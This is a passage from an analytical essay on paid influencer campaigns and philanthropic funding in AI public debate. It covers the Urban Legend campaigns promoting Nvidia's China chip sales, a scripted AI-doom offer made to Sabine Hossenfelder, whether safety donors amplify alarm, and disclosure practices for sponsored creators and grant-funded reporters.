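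Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links. Most were about subjects other than AI, but he found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Their most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the government was right about selling chips to China. Several campaigns helped Nvidia, which makes the chips. Only one post that he describes was labeled as an advertisement, and it named Build American AI. Other posts promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, the group whose campaign David Sacks had endorsed.

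Some of the articles were probably paid for as well. The site Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored. Another site published an unsigned piece praising Nvidia's sales to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours of publication.

The shared tracking address is strong evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, since unconnected people are unlikely to all use the same one. It is much weaker evidence about who paid. A campaign that helps Nvidia could come from Nvidia, from a group that agrees with it, or from somebody who wants to please the White House. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) calls the campaigns alleged, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic's parent organisation campaigns against AI companies and has taken money from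 Jaan Tallinn, but it published the data behind the article, so readers can follow the links themselves.

Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or pro-safety. Urban Legend works for clients who disagree with each other, so someone may have been paying the same influencers to promote warnings about AI.

### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube channel, said in a video on 5 September 2026 that a lobbying agency had offered her a large sum to tell viewers that AI was about to destroy humanity, according to Huxiu's account of the video. The script, already written, specified which papers to cite, which warnings to repeat and how frightened to look, and left her little room to change anything. She turned the offer down.

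The agency would not name its client. Huxiu does not give the agency's name or the sum, and found nothing else that would help trace the money. The client may have been an AI safety group, which would fit the message. But rivals of the leading AI companies also had reasons to want such a video, and so did anyone hoping to expose a creator for taking the money. There is also no way to tell how many others got the same script and agreed to read it.

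Hossenfelder had no obvious reason to invent the offer, and she spoke three days before Coxon's thread popularized the accusation that people were being paid to spread alarm about AI. She also said that people were paying for optimism about AI in the same way, and that most such deals stay secret. Her account is decent evidence that somebody was paying for scripted warnings, but it isn't enough to show where most warnings come from.

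### Does funding buy alarm?

In a post on X in late 2025, Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. People who have little in common with him make the same charge. The journalist Tenbarge (2026), for example, blames a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*.

Defenders of the funders answer that the grants go to people who were already worried about AI. This is right about the best-known figures. Miles made videos for years without funding, Yudkowsky was writing about AI risk before there was much money in the field, and his book lost money. People were worried about AI in 2009, when hardly anyone could earn a living by working on the problem.

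It is less convincing about the people funders have recruited recently. The Frame Fellowship's first group included someone who used to make videos about novels. The fellowship required most of the fellows' output to be about AI, which changed what they talked about but may not have changed what they thought, because the rule didn't require them to predict disaster. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI in relation to work and jobs, for an audience that is about 70 per cent women.

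Money can also change what the public hears without changing any speaker's opinion. If 100 creators each make one video a month and ten of them are worried about AI, those ten make 10 per cent of the videos. If a donor then pays the ten to work full time and each makes five a month, their share rises to 50 out of 140, or 36 per cent, though everybody is sincere. So the funders' defenders can be right about every individual creator while Sacks is partly right about the overall mix of videos.

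Comparing creators who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would help separate these explanations. If the winners' videos became more alarming over the next year and the others' did not, the money probably had an effect. If both groups' videos became more alarming, the news would be a better explanation. Funders have the lists of rejected applicants and could run this test cheaply. It would also help to see contracts, especially any clause that lets the sponsor approve a script, and a record of what happened to grantees who contradicted their funder.

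What people watched and objected to also weakens the claim that donors manufactured public distrust. Existential risk was a tiny part of what people watched about AI in 2026, and much of the hostility concerned art and jobs, which the donors had mostly ignored. Leading the Future's supporters were also spending heavily at the time, but opinion moved against them.

Sacks's charge leaves out the funders' own investments. Macroscopic bought shares in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors. If Anthropic does well, these funders have more to give away. The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would halt the most advanced AI, would presumably cost them a great deal. The funders therefore have a reason to prefer warnings that lead to moderate regulation. Kokotajlo told The Washington Post, for an article on AI safety influencers, that there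 was a real risk of many people in AI safety being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

### What audiences are told

American consumer rules require people who are paid to recommend a product to say so clearly, but the rules usually don't cover opinions about chip exports or superintelligence. Election law makes super PACs report their donors and spending, but it does not generally make paid influencers label their posts, and groups like Build American AI can withhold their donors' names. Platforms have their own rules, which people often ignore. The Mozilla Foundation found creators with ties to political groups on the left and the right posting on TikTok, which bans political advertising, without making clear whether anyone was paying them. It also cites a 2020 *Reuters* report that a progressive committee had paid for unlabeled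 posts supporting Biden.

Sponsored creators differ in how they handle disclosure and independence. SciShow told viewers that ControlAI had sponsored its episode, and Hank Green has said publicly that he leans against ControlAI's main claim. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel without a sponsor. That is about as much independence as a sponsored creator can show. But most viewers learn little from the name of a sponsor they have never heard of, and the blog fromjason.xyz still objects to Green's AI video because viewers learn nothing about the billionaires behind the groups whose statements it uses.

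The Future of Life Institute publicly lists Protect What's Human among the projects on its website, but people who see a recruited veteran's post in their feed probably won't check who runs the project. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses another group, Humans First, of presenting itself as an ordinary grassroots movement without mentioning that its two founders worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. If that is accurate, visitors to Humans First's website had good reason to feel misled, whatever they thought of the group's aims.

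News organisations rely on firewalls, which are rules that keep funders out of editorial decisions. Tarbell pays the salaries of reporters working for up to two years at outlets such as *TIME*, *The Guardian*, Bloomberg and NBC News. The host newsroom edits their work, and articles that Tarbell funds carry a credit line. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* treats the average payment in its title as evidence of a fear factory. For someone earning $80,000 a year, $7,600 is about five weeks' pay, which is plausible for an investigation but generous for a short news story.

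Even if an editorial firewall stops a funder from choosing the headline, the funder has still chosen to pay for a reporter on AI when the newsroom might have preferred one on housing. Tarbell also presumably picks people who find the subject important. The effect is similar to that of the donor who pays ten creators worried about AI to work full time.

Newspapers have conflicts of interest that don't involve grants. The Washington Post's article on AI safety influencers discloses in brackets that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. The disclosure appears where readers need it, directly after a quote from OpenAI's head of global affairs blaming "doomers" for an attack on Sam Altman's home. Readers of The Dossier, Jordan Schachtel's own publication, would benefit from a similar note about his job at Innovation Council Action and the influencers who were probably paid to promote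 his articles.
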